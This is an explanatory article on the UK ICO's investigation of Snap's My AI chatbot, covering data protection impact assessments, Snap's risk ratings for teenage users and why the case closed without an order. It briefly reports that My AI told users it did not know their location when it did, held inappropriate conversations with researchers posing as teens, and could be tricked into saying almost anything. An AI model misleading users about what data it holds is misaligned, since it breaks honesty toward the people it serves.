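# The UK data regulator's investigation of Snap's My AI chatbot, 2023–2024

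## My AI and the duty to assess risk before launch

Snap, the American company that runs the messaging app Snapchat, added a chatbot called My AI to the app in February 2023. That October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' personal data before launch, especially for users aged 13 to 17. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an order, because Snap had by then produced a much fuller assessment.

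The document at issue is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which UK law requires an organisation to write before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The ICO examined whether Snap had thought the risks through in writing and on time. It did not rule on whether My AI was safe, or on whether Snap's handling of data was lawful in general. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a 60-page document dated 21 May 2024. The ICO posted it on 19 June under the heading *Other decisions* (2024), with many figures and some technical details blacked out.

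### What Snap launched

Snap first considered a generative AI feature (one that produces new text or images in response to a request) in January 2023. It released My AI on 27 February, first to subscribers to Snapchat+, a paid tier costing $3.99 a month. The chatbot was pinned to the top of the chat tab, above the user's conversations with friends (Papachristou, 2023, *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot*). Snap sometimes gives new features to Snapchat+ subscribers first to see how its most engaged users respond.

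Snap's launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), suggested asking the chatbot for birthday present ideas or a haiku about cheese. It also warned that My AI was "prone to hallucination", meaning that it could state false things as fact, and that people could trick it into saying just about anything. The post said that Snap would store all conversations and might review them, and it told users not to share secrets with the chatbot or rely on its advice.

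Seven weeks later, on 19 April, Snap opened My AI to every Snapchat user in the UK. Engadget's *Snapchat is expanding ChatGPT-powered ‘My AI’ service to all users* reported that people were already exchanging 2 million messages a day with it. By then the Washington Post had reported that the chatbot held inappropriate conversations with researchers who posed as teenagers. Snap responded that it had added moderation technology and trained the chatbot to consider the user's age. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) reported that Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, and described My AI as the first generative AI inside a major messaging platform in the country. Users who did not pay for Snapchat+ could ignore the chatbot but not remove it from the top of their chat feed.

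My AI ran on OpenAI's GPT, a large language model, which is a system that learns from very large amounts of text how to predict and generate text. Snap used GPT through an application programming interface (API), which OpenAI offers to outside developers, and wrote its own user interface and instructions for the model. MediaPost's *Snapchat Brings Google Gemini To 'My AI'* reported that Snap later added Google's Gemini. Snap's current description mentions only "generative AI" and doesn't name a supplier.

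### One question about Mexican food

Snap's first four DPIAs for My AI used the example of someone asking where to find the best Mexican food in town. If a 15-year-old in Leeds asked this, Snap would send much more data outside its systems than the question itself, which resembles a search engine query.

Snap sends OpenAI the text, a batch of the user's earlier queries to My AI (the ICO blacked out how many), and a flag showing whether the age on the user's profile falls between 13 and 17. It also sends the user's city, if the user has given Snapchat access to their location, and instructions on how My AI should respond, which Snap calls "rules" or "prompts". By November 2023 Snap was also sending the personality that the user had set for the chatbot and "Memories", short summaries of past conversations that allow My AI to bring up facts about the user later.

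OpenAI's model takes all of this as its input and generates a reply, in this case some restaurants in Leeds. The answer depends on the city. Two days after the general release, Fortune (2023) reported that My AI was telling users it did not know their location when it had access to that data. Snap responded on 26 April with *An Explainer* (2023), writing that My AI collected no new location data and could use location only where the user had already shared it with Snapchat. Snap also changed the chatbot to be clearer about when it knew where someone was. Even if all of this is true, a teenager who turned on location to appear on a friend's map would not necessarily have expected a chatbot to use it, and a risk assessment is the natural place to notice that gap.

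Snap checks each reply against a list of terms before the user sees it. If the reply contains any of them, the user sees an error message instead. Queries on certain sensitive subjects, which the ICO also blacked out, bring up vetted information and self-help resources. Users can also send My AI photographs, which Snap first runs through moderation models. If a photograph fails, the user gets a generic response.

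To place advertisements in My AI's replies, Snap uses a separate model to look for commercial intent in what users write, which a question about restaurants might show. When the model finds it, Snap sends the query to Microsoft, its advertising supplier, along with the user's age bracket, a unique identifier and other metadata such as the IP address. Microsoft generates a matching advertisement, and Snap inserts it in the reply. Microsoft (2024) calls these advertisements "Sponsored Links". Its contract with Snap forbids it to use the data to build profiles of My AI users. The licence agreement is dated 12 May 2023, so this part of the system seems to have been added some weeks after the general release. Snap also extracts keywords from queries to help it choose advertisements elsewhere in Snapchat.

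A single question to My AI can pass through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft. Under data protection law, Snap is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, while OpenAI and Microsoft are processors, which handle it on Snap's behalf.

Snapchat became known for messages that delete themselves, and chats between friends still do so by default. Snap, however, keeps exchanges with My AI until the user deletes them or for the lifetime of the account, and keeps the metadata for 180 days. Both kinds of conversation appeared in the same list, so a user could switch from one to the other with a tap.

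### How many of the users were children

Snap provided the ICO with figures for users aged 13 to 17. The ICO redacted the absolute numbers but left the percentages, which are shares of four different groups.

| UK group | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Snapchat users | Reported May 2024 | about 14.5% |
| Daily active Snapchat+ subscribers | March 2023 | about 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users before the general release | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | about 35.5% |
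| Monthly My AI users | April 2023 | about 13% |

During the subscriber-only weeks, which served partly as a trial, more than a third of the people using My AI on a given day were under 18, although under-18s made up only about a quarter of active subscribers. If the periods behind these two figures are close enough to compare, teenage subscribers were roughly 1.6 times as likely as adult subscribers to use the chatbot on any given day.

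The general release brought in a much larger and older population, and a monthly count includes people who tried the chatbot once out of curiosity, so the drop to 13% in April does not mean that teenagers lost interest. The number of children using it very probably rose. In October 2023 the ICO wrote of "several million" My AI users in the UK, and 13% of even three million would be 390,000. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not describe the same month.

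The age groups in the table may also be inaccurate because Snapchat's users report their own dates of birth. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* warns investors that its age data may differ from users' actual ages. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old would count as an adult in every row unless Snap corrected for it.

### What the law required

The relevant rules are Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR, which cover data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and prior consultation. The UK GDPR is the general data protection law that the UK kept from the EU after Brexit, and it applies alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. This section describes the law as it stood in 2023. Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and official guidance on DPIAs is under review because of it.

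Article 35(1) requires a DPIA where a type of processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Processing covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting, storing and sharing it. The article names the use of new technologies as a reason to expect high risk. *Data protection impact assessments*, a government guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA: extensive automated profiling with significant effects on people, large-scale use of special category or criminal offence data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Special category data is information the law protects more strictly, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. A chatbot that invites people to type whatever is on their minds will receive plenty of this data, even if the company doesn't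 seek it.

The controller must carry out the assessment "prior to the processing", which for My AI meant before 27 February 2023. Under Article 35(11), the controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, and extending My AI from a paid tier to all of Snapchat looks like a clear case of such a change.

Article 35(7) lists four things that a DPIA must contain:

- **(a)** A systematic description of the processing and its purposes. For the Mexican food question, this means roughly the chain of steps set out above, with who receives what and why.
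- **(b)** An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes. Does a restaurant recommendation need the user's earlier queries, or would the city be enough?
- **(c)** An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The ICO reads this broadly, to cover the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights as well as data protection. It expects the controller to consider both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.
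- **(d)** The measures the controller plans to take against those risks. In the ICO's view the DPIA must also record what effect each measure has, which is harder than listing them.

These rules do not require a company to eliminate risk, and in most cases it does not have to show its DPIA to the regulator before launch. The exception is in Article 36, under which a controller must consult the ICO before starting if its DPIA shows that the project would pose a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce it.

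The ICO applies that wording to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Read literally, it could cover any project that would be dangerous without safeguards, which is most projects that need a DPIA. A company that scores a risk as high at first but medium after safeguards can go ahead. If the score is still high, the company must stop and consult the ICO, which can delay the launch. The ICO has up to eight weeks to respond with written advice and can extend that by six weeks. Snap took about eight weeks to go from first considering a generative AI feature to releasing one.

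The duty to assess risk is more demanding when a service has child users. According to the recitals to the UK GDPR, which explain its purposes, children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks of handing over personal data and of their rights over it. New technology adds to this problem because people cannot make much of a choice about what to type if they do not understand where it goes, and in early 2023 hardly anyone of any age had much experience with chatbots of this kind. My AI combined new technology with young users, and internal Snap material described it as an "AI best friend". When the ICO announced its provisional findings, it said the risk assessment was particularly important here because the technology was innovative and the users included 13-to-17-year-olds.

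The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually known as the Children's Code, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use, such as Snapchat. One standard is to carry out a DPIA. Others cover transparency, location data, parental controls and profiling.

### What the ICO can do about a breach

An information notice is a formal demand for documents or answers. A preliminary enforcement notice sets out what the ICO provisionally thinks is wrong and what it may order, and lets the recipient reply before any order becomes binding. An enforcement notice is a binding order that can require an organisation to take particular steps or stop using the data. The recipient can appeal it.

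The ICO can also impose a fine. The maximum for a breach of Article 35 is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Snap's revenue in 2023 was about $4.6 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $92 million. The limits rise to £17.5 million or 4% for an organisation that disobeys an enforcement notice.

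## How the investigation ran and why it ended without an order

On 17 March 2023, eighteen days after My AI reached Snapchat+ subscribers, Snap emailed the ICO to ask for a meeting and put the chatbot on the draft agenda. According to the ICO, Snap opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April, the day before the meeting.

Snap had written two data protection impact assessments by then. The first was dated Friday 24 February, and Snap released My AI to subscribers the following Monday. The second was dated 13 April, six days before the general release.

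### The ICO asks for the assessment

Between Snap's email and the meeting, the ICO published a list of questions for any organisation that develops or uses generative AI with personal data. They appeared on 3 April in a blog post by Stephen Almond, the ICO's Executive Director of Regulatory Risk, who signed the final decision on My AI a year later. The ICO's *Generative AI* (2023) asked:

1. What is your lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent or legitimate interests?
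2. Are you a controller, a joint controller or a processor?
3. Have you prepared a DPIA?
4. How will you tell people what you do with their data?
5. How will you reduce security risks, including attacks that draw personal data out of a model?
6. How will you limit the data you collect to what you need?
7. How will you respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data?
8. Will you use generative AI to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects and no human involvement?

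Almond wrote that the ICO would ask organisations these questions. It emailed the questions to Snap on the afternoon of the meeting, and on 17 May it also asked informally for the DPIA.

Snap declined to send the DPIA, which it called a "live document" that was still changing as the company learned from the launch. Snap wrote that it "was not minded to share it at this stage". It preferred to answer the questions in the blog first and see whether that satisfied the ICO.

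This was a weak reason. Every DPIA should change as the project changes. In the post, Almond told organisations to keep their DPIAs up to date, but also to assess the risks before they started using personal data. Snap should therefore have had a version from before the launch, and it did. The ICO could have read that version while Snap worked on the next one.

On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice for every version of the DPIA, which Snap could not refuse as it could an informal request. Snap's third version is dated the same day. On 26 May Snap sent only a fourth version, dated that day. It supplied the three earlier versions, with parts blacked out, on 31 May after the ICO asked again.

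The redactions covered links to internal documents, which the DPIAs listed under "Resources". Snap argued that disclosing the links could endanger its data security, and said this had recently happened with a submission to a different regulator. It also told the ICO that the redacted material was not "material or substantive" to the inquiry. This is hard to reconcile with its later statement that the listed documents, known inside Snap as "Quips", contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments of My AI. If they did, the links would have shown the ICO where to find those assessments.

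Snap provided unredacted copies of all four DPIAs on 5 June, after the ICO insisted. In a speech that month, announced in the ICO's *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023), Almond urged businesses to look at the risks of generative AI as well as the market for it. On 23 June the ICO told Snap that it was investigating possible breaches of Articles 35 and 36. In a second information notice issued that day, it asked how Snap had decided to introduce My AI and assessed its risks, and again sought documents from the "Resources" lists.

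### The order the ICO proposed

The ICO issued its preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October 2023. It provisionally found that Snap had breached Article 35 by launching My AI without an adequate DPIA, because the assessments fell short on all four elements the law requires. It also provisionally found that Snap had breached Article 36 by not consulting the ICO before launch, as it was required to do because its own DPIAs recorded a high risk to users aged 13 to 17.

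The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop using UK Snapchat users' personal data for any purpose connected with My AI. The ban would last until Snap had given the ICO a revised DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the DPIA complied with Article 35. In practice, Snap would have had to withdraw the chatbot from the UK until then. The written confirmation was a demanding condition, since a company normally decides for itself whether its DPIA is good enough.

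John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said in the ICO's announcement that the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure" by Snap to properly examine, before launching My AI, how it might affect the privacy of children and other users. In the same announcement, the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had broken the law. The Stack, a technology news site, remarked that this combination would frustrate Snap. It was awkward for the company because most people who heard about the case that week would have remembered the criticism and not the caveat.

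A Snap spokeswoman replied in The Independent's *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot* that My AI had been through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its release. NDTV's *Snapchat's AI chatbot may pose privacy risks to children* reported Snap's promise to keep working with the ICO until the regulator was comfortable with the company's risk assessment procedures.

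### Snap's defence and its new assessment

Snap defended its existing assessments and also wrote a better one. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gave 27 October as the deadline for a response. The ICO received Snap's written representations on 3 November and considered them in full. In them, Snap described its DPIA process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". On 22 November, just under seven weeks after the preliminary notice, Snap submitted a fifth DPIA that replaced all the others.

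The proposed order would have required a revised DPIA, and the ICO now had one. The ICO still had to decide whether the new document was good enough and whether Snap had breached Article 36.

Snap sent a further outline of its case on 11 December, after the deadline for written argument, and the ICO accepted that too. On 14 December Snap's executives and lawyers appeared at a hearing at the ICO's offices. Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, a law firm's analysis of the case, calls this step somewhat unusual. The ICO sent more questions in January 2024, and Snap answered them on 2 February. Later that month Snap reported changes to its privacy policy, the message users see when they first open My AI, its tools for parents and the fifth DPIA.

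On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap had complied with Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023" and had not breached Article 36, so it had no grounds for the enforcement notice it had proposed. Bird & Bird explain that once an organisation has done what the law requires, an enforcement notice cannot require anything more of it. A fine or a reprimand addresses past conduct, but the ICO imposed neither. The wording of its decision leaves unclear whether Snap had complied during the nine months before 22 November.

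### Which Snap company was responsible

The preliminary notice named two companies: Snap Inc., the American parent, and Snap Group Limited, its UK subsidiary. The ICO provisionally treated both as controllers. It relied on the subsidiary's annual report for 2021, which stated that the subsidiary made its money mainly from advertising. If the subsidiary sold the advertisements on Snapchat, it might also have helped decide how My AI used people's data.

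Snap replied that Snap Inc. alone made those decisions and that the subsidiary only resold Snapchat to users in the UK. The fifth DPIA added that the advertisements in My AI came through Snap's advertising processors, and that advertisers did not buy them from Snap's local companies. Both statements are consistent with the annual report, since the subsidiary could earn advertising revenue from the rest of Snapchat without deciding anything about My AI.

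The ICO found support for this in an answer Snap had given the previous July. When asked who had been involved in deciding to introduce My AI, Snap had listed only senior executives and teams at Snap Inc. That answer is better evidence than the fifth DPIA, which Snap wrote after learning that the ICO disputed the point. The ICO concluded that Snap Inc. was the only controller.

My AI was still subject to UK law despite the finding. The UK GDPR covers a foreign controller that uses data in the context of an establishment in the UK, and the ICO held that either Snap's London office or its subsidiary was enough to meet this condition. The UK GDPR also covers a foreign company that offers services to people in the UK, and Snap accepted that it did so.

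### "High" and "accepted"

The allegation about prior consultation rested on two table entries about the risk left after safeguards. In all four early DPIAs, Snap wrote that My AI's risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. It rated harm to them as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as "high". In the next part of the document, which was supposed to account for safeguards, Snap recorded the risk to teenagers as "accepted" and the residual risk as still "high".

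Taken at face value, those entries meant that Snap could not lawfully launch before consulting the ICO. Its email of 17 March did not meet this requirement, because prior consultation requires the company to submit its DPIA and wait for a response before it starts using the data. If Snap had submitted the first DPIA on the day it was dated, the ICO's basic eight weeks would have run until 21 April, two days after the general release. In a complex case, the ICO could have taken until 2 June. Under its current guidance, the ICO can respond by letting the project go ahead, giving advice, issuing a formal warning, or limiting or banning the project.

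Snap said the table was wrong. In a witness statement formally declared to be true, a senior executive said that Snap had concluded at meetings from 22 to 24 February 2023 that it had dealt with every high risk, including those to children, and that the remaining risk to children was medium. Snap said someone had recorded this incorrectly in the first DPIA, and the team had repeated the mistake in the next three without noticing.

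The ICO accepted Snap's explanation but had reservations. It noted "some inconsistency" in the details Snap had given about its process and the error, and pointed out that a supposedly rigorous process had let such an important mistake through four times.

The explanation is plausible. "High" was the right entry for the risk before safeguards, and someone could easily have repeated it in the column for the risk after safeguards. Copying would also explain why the same entry appears in three later versions. And it would have been strange for Snap to knowingly record a conclusion that obliged it to consult the regulator, and then not consult.

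The table also marked the risk as "accepted", which fits poorly with Snap's account. The October 2022 version of the ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2018), which was current when Snap wrote its table, tells organisations to record whether they have eliminated, reduced or accepted each risk. If safeguards had brought the risk to teenagers down from high to medium, the natural entry would have been "reduced". Snap may have used "accepted" loosely, since a company can also accept a medium risk, but if its account is right, both "high" and "accepted" were misleading.

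It is also unclear what had lowered the risk. The first two DPIAs contained no additional safeguards for children, although they described children's risks as compounded. Any reduction would have had to come from the general safeguards, and the DPIAs did not explain how. Snap also dated the third and fourth versions after the ICO had asked to see the document, so one would expect someone to have read the entry on children carefully.

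There is little public evidence of what Snap actually concluded in February 2023. The decision cites the witness statement and Snap's written argument, both of which came after the preliminary notice, and it mentions no minutes of the meetings. Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, a law firm's report on the case, refers to "accompanying evidence", which the decision does not describe. The ICO's conclusion is defensible as a finding about what Snap's staff believed, but the ICO did not say that they had good reason to believe it.

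### Risk before or after safeguards

Snap's mistake mattered only because the ICO applies Article 36(1) to residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. Read literally, the words "in the absence of measures" would have required Snap to consult the ICO anyway, because all four early DPIAs rated the risk to teenagers as high before safeguards. Nobody has suggested that those ratings were errors.

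One of the UK GDPR's recitals supports the ICO's reading, although recitals do not themselves impose duties. *Recital 94 UK GDPR*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats the language about risk in the absence of safeguards. It adds that the controller must also be "of the opinion that the risk cannot be mitigated by reasonable means", given the available technology and the cost. A company that has already reduced the risk would not hold that opinion.

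The ICO had adopted this reading by 2018, years before it investigated Snap. Its guidance that year told companies to focus on "residual risk" and said they need not consult the ICO if they had reduced a high risk so that it was no longer high. The October 2022 version and the guidance now on its website use the same wording. There is also a practical case for this reading, because the literal one would send a large share of all mandatory DPIAs to the ICO, which wrote in 2018 that it expected to receive only a small percentage. The literal reading would even have required Snap to consult the ICO about the fifth DPIA, which rates the risk of My AI showing teenagers unsuitable content as high before safeguards and medium after them.

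The recital's emphasis on the controller's opinion also supports the way the ICO treated Snap's DPIAs. Article 36(1) refers to what the DPIA "indicates", and Snap's DPIAs indicated a high residual risk four times. The ICO instead went by what Snap had actually concluded. But this approach makes the written record less dependable for a regulator, which may have no other way of knowing what a company thought before a launch.

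A company that finds a risk it cannot reduce must stop and consult the ICO, but this duty depends on the company's own assessment. A company that assesses its risks badly may conclude that they are under control and go ahead. Article 35 guards against this by requiring a proper assessment, and the ICO had provisionally found that Snap's first four DPIAs did not meet that requirement.

### What the ICO did not decide

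The decision covers Snap's compliance with Articles 35 and 36 as of 22 November 2023. The ICO wrote that it had not assessed Snap's wider use of data in My AI or its general compliance with data protection law.

The investigation left open whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data. Snap cited consent, contract and legitimate interests. For special category data, such as a teenager's messages about their health or sexuality, it cited explicit consent and substantial public interest, along with an exemption that Bird & Bird describe as protecting freedom of expression. The ICO was satisfied that the fifth DPIA listed these grounds, but did not examine whether any of them was valid.

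The ICO also did not decide whether Snap keeps conversations for too long. The law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Snap argued that its practice matched what users expect of messaging and camera platforms, and the ICO made no finding on that claim. Snapchat deletes chats between friends by default, which gives some reason to doubt it.

The ICO also declined to endorse some of the judgments in the fifth DPIA. Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, and so would not be inclined to tell it more sensitive things. The ICO treated this as evidence that Snap had considered the question, but took no position on whether Snap was right. It did the same with Snap's view of what users of free online services expect advertisers to do with their data.

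Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons concluded that the decision did not give My AI an unequivocal "all clear". The ICO said in the statement that closed the case, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), that it would continue to monitor My AI's rollout and how Snap dealt with new risks.

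## What the rejected assessments lacked and the accepted one contained

Article 35(7) describes the contents of a DPIA in four short paragraphs. Most of the practical detail comes from the ICO's non-binding guidance, *How do we do a DPIA?* The ICO checked Snap's fifth DPIA against that guidance point by point.

Morgan, Kowalski and Burke (2024) point out in *The Data Protection Impact Assessment takes centre stage* that the preliminary notice effectively gave Snap a checklist for the accepted assessment. It is therefore unsurprising that the assessment addresses the ICO's complaints so closely, but the match shows quite precisely what the ICO wanted to see.

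### Describing where the data goes

The first four DPIAs were weakest on advertising. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately explained how it used personal data or OpenAI's model to show advertisements, or which categories of data it used for them. Snap had also not explained how it used what it learned from people's queries to personalise My AI and target advertisements across Snapchat. It had not clearly stated how long it kept each category of data.

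In the fifth DPIA, Snap set out step by step what it, OpenAI and Microsoft each do to produce a reply. It described text replies to text, text replies to photographs, and picture replies to photographs separately. It also listed what each supplier receives, which for Microsoft includes the query, identifier, metadata and the reply from OpenAI's model.

Nineteen days earlier, Snap had said in its written representations that Microsoft also received the user's age bracket. The ICO's summary of the fifth DPIA does not include the age bracket, and the ICO does not explain the difference in its decision. Such a list is useful because an engineer could check it against the system to find out whether Microsoft received the age bracket.

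Snap also recorded its own retention periods, such as 180 days for metadata, and those its contracts impose on suppliers. The ICO considered that Snap could not assess the risks without this information. A breach exposes much less if the system holds a week of a teenager's messages rather than several years of them. Morgan and colleagues write that their clients often overlook retention.

The fifth DPIA also covers staff access to conversations with My AI. Snap employees must request access, and administrators from both the privacy and engineering teams must approve it. Access expires automatically after a short time, and Snap logs and audits it.

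The early versions gave no user numbers. In the fourth, Snap wrote only that its Data Science Team had the "most up to date numbers". The fifth gave average daily and monthly user numbers for the UK, the EU and the world. In it, Snap also noted that users type things about other people, so it processes those people's data too.

The early DPIAs did not clearly describe the special category data that My AI was likely to receive, or state whether advertising partners would get it. Yet Snap had kept a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023, which the ICO cited as evidence that the chatbot was handling data about ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The fifth DPIA said that conversations could "in principle" include these and other kinds of special category data, such as health and political views, which is oddly tentative given the log. The decision does not report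 a clear answer on whether advertising partners would receive such data. Microsoft receives the query itself, so a user who asks where to buy a particular medicine could reveal a health condition to it, unless one of Snap's filters prevents this.

Under the guidance, an assessment should also describe the context, including current public concerns. The ICO had pointed Snap to a Financial Times article about unreliable answers, over-reliance, jobs and copyright, and to a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that language models could help criminals. Snap responded by discussing public concerns and how new the technology was. Some of these subjects, such as copyright, have little to do with users' privacy, so an assessment can probably cover them briefly.

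One way to check the whole description is to trace one message from one user, such as the 15-year-old in Leeds. An outsider with only the DPIA should be able to work out who receives the message, who can read it and when Snap will delete it.

### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

The ICO tells companies assessing necessity and proportionality to consider whether their plans help to achieve their purpose, and whether there is another reasonable way to get the same result. Its narrower complaint about Snap was that the company had not considered how My AI differed from Snapchat's own search function and other online services that answer queries, or whether people would share different information with a chatbot.

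Snap concluded in the fifth DPIA that users would be "more tentative", which the ICO noted without endorsing. But in the same DPIA, Snap rated it probable that users would share special category data and listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk. These views are compatible if adults hold back and teenagers do not, but a careful DPIA would include that explanation.

Snap seems to have given less attention to other reasonable options, such as sending OpenAI fewer earlier messages. The decision describes no such analysis, although the ICO notes that the decision does not discuss every element of the fifth DPIA. It does mention that Snap limits the data by not having My AI collect information about what users do elsewhere in Snapchat.

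### The Bridges test

The ICO's readiness to accept reasoning that it did not endorse is consistent with *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), a High Court case about facial recognition. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, arguing among other things that the force's DPIA was defective. Police forces write DPIAs under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which imposes duties similar to those in Article 35.

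The High Court held that a controller must comply with the duty, and that a reasonable attempt is not enough. The controller must exercise "reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". It fails if it proceeds on a "demonstrably false" footing or in a manner that is "clearly lacking". But a court will "overstep the mark" if it tries to second-guess a conscientious assessment. The judges wrote that the Information Commissioner should take the same approach. The ICO's decision on Snap quotes the test for failure but not the limit on second-guessing, though the ICO seems to have respected that limit in practice.

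One-word risk ratings clearly fail this test, because a reader cannot see any enquiry or consideration behind them. The "more tentative" conclusion is harder to fault, because Snap had considered the question and nobody has shown its answer to be false, though it may well be wrong, especially about teenagers.

The police won on this point in 2019 but lost on appeal. The Court of Appeal acknowledged in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020) that the force had tried to deal with privacy in its DPIA. However, the force had assumed that its cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The court found that they did, because the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had therefore not properly assessed the risks or the measures against them.

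A diligent DPIA can still fail because of a mistaken legal assumption. The ICO did not examine Snap's legal grounds for using My AI data, and a serious error in them could in principle undermine the fifth DPIA as well.

### Seven risks and their ratings

Snap's early risk assessment was a table of one-word entries. For the risk of biased, inappropriate or misleading answers, Bird & Bird report that Snap entered "probable" for likelihood, "significant" for severity and "high" overall. Snap gave no reasons for these ratings. The ICO also provisionally found that Snap had not assessed the risks of targeting advertisements at teenagers, of handling special category data on a large scale, or of users not understanding what a new technology did with their data.

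In the fifth DPIA, Snap identified seven risks:

1. My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers.
2. Users may share special category data or information about criminal offences, which would do more harm if it leaked.
3. Someone may gain access to conversations, or use them, without authorisation.
4. Users aged 13 to 17 may overshare, or rely too much on My AI for emotional support, answers and entertainment, and become isolated or lonely.
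5. Users who cannot remove My AI from their chat feed may wrongly assume that it uses their data even if they never talk to it.
6. A user's approximate location, combined with what they type, may help someone identify them and expose them to physical harm.
7. My AI may process data about people who never chose to use it.

The ICO expects a DPIA to cover emotional harm, such as loneliness, as well as physical and material harm.

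Snap rated each risk with a matrix, a grid that has likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each box in the grid contains an overall rating. The scale in the University of Roehampton's *DPIA template* is typical: harm can be remote, possible or probable, and minimal, significant or severe, while the overall risk is low, medium or high. Here are four of Snap's ratings, three of them from its separate assessment of risks to teenagers:

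| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Before measures | After measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share special category data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

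Snap reasoned that exposure to unsuitable content, including advertisements, could harm teenagers' safety and wellbeing. To reduce this risk, it relied on measures such as telling OpenAI's model the user's age bracket and giving parents information about their teenager's use of My AI. These measures will sometimes fail, so a drop in risk from high to medium is believable.

Snap was more optimistic about teenagers' understanding. It wrote that teenagers might misjudge the implications of using My AI and be less likely to exercise their rights, such as asking for their data, but concluded that its measures "strongly reduced" the risk, from high to low. That is a large reduction for measures that consist mainly of explanations, and the decision cites no evidence that teenagers read or understood them.

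Snap gave the special category data risk the same likelihood and severity as the two risks above it in the table, but rated it medium overall and the others high. A matrix with one rating for each combination of likelihood and severity cannot produce both results. Snap also gave a medium rating to harmful profiling, which it considered only a remote possibility. The ICO wrote that Snap had followed the recommended matrix, and did not comment on the discrepancy.

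Snap may have used "probable" to mean different things in different rows. According to the ICO, Snap concluded that it would probably *process* special category data, which is not itself a harm. The harm Snap described would occur if someone then disclosed or misused the data, which is less likely. The guidance is to rate the likelihood of harm, so on this reading Snap should have entered a lower likelihood and explained why.

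The discrepancy could have had legal consequences. Snap rated the special category risk medium both before and after its measures. If it had started at high, as it did for the other two risks, and the measures had still not changed the rating, it would have had to consult the ICO. A writer should check that the same pair of ratings always gives the same total and explain any exception beside it.

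### The Children's Code, standard by standard

For users aged 13 to 17, Snap went through all 15 standards of the Children's Code. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) lists them as the best interests of the child, DPIAs, age appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, policies and community standards, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys and devices, and online tools. The Code's standard on *Data protection impact assessments* requires companies to document their compliance with the Code in the DPIA.

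Snap's section numbers appear to follow the Code's order. Unsuitable content comes under age appropriate application, poor understanding under transparency, and homework under detrimental use of data. Going through an outside list makes a company consider risks it might have missed or preferred to skip.

The decision reports Snap's reasoning on only a few of the standards. More detail on nudging would be useful, because the ICO's *Code standards* say a service must not use nudge techniques to lead children to provide unnecessary personal data, and Snap had pinned an "AI best friend" to the top of children's chat lists. The standards also require services to give children an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them, which is relevant to Snap's parental tools.

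The decision also does not mention whether Snap asked any users, teenagers or parents for their views. Under the ICO's guidance, companies should do this or record why they did not, and should record the advice of their data protection officer if they have one. A writer who copied only the features the ICO praised in its decision could still fall short of the guidance. The ICO's *Sample Data protection impact assessment*, written for an imaginary mobile game for children, is a useful second model.

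The law has also moved closer to the Code since Snap wrote the fifth DPIA. Since 5 February 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing their safeguards, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

### Measures for teenagers and rejected alternatives

The first two DPIAs contained no measures specific to teenagers. The fifth contains several.

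Snap assigns each user an age range based on the lower of their declared age and the age Snap infers. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old would therefore count as under 18 if Snap inferred their age correctly. Snap passes the age range to OpenAI and uses it to instruct My AI to respond suitably on subjects such as alcohol. This measure depends on the model following instructions, and Snap had warned at launch that people could trick My AI. The decision cites no tests of how often the instruction works.

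Parents can use Family Centre, Snap's set of parental tools, to see whether their teenager is talking to My AI. By February 2024 they could also switch the chatbot off. Switching it off is a more dependable safeguard, but only for teenagers whose parents use Family Centre.

Snap also limited My AI's usefulness for homework because it was concerned that teenagers would plagiarise the chatbot's answers and fail to develop their own research skills. My AI refuses to write essays, and Snap made it less helpful with such tasks in another way, which the ICO redacted.

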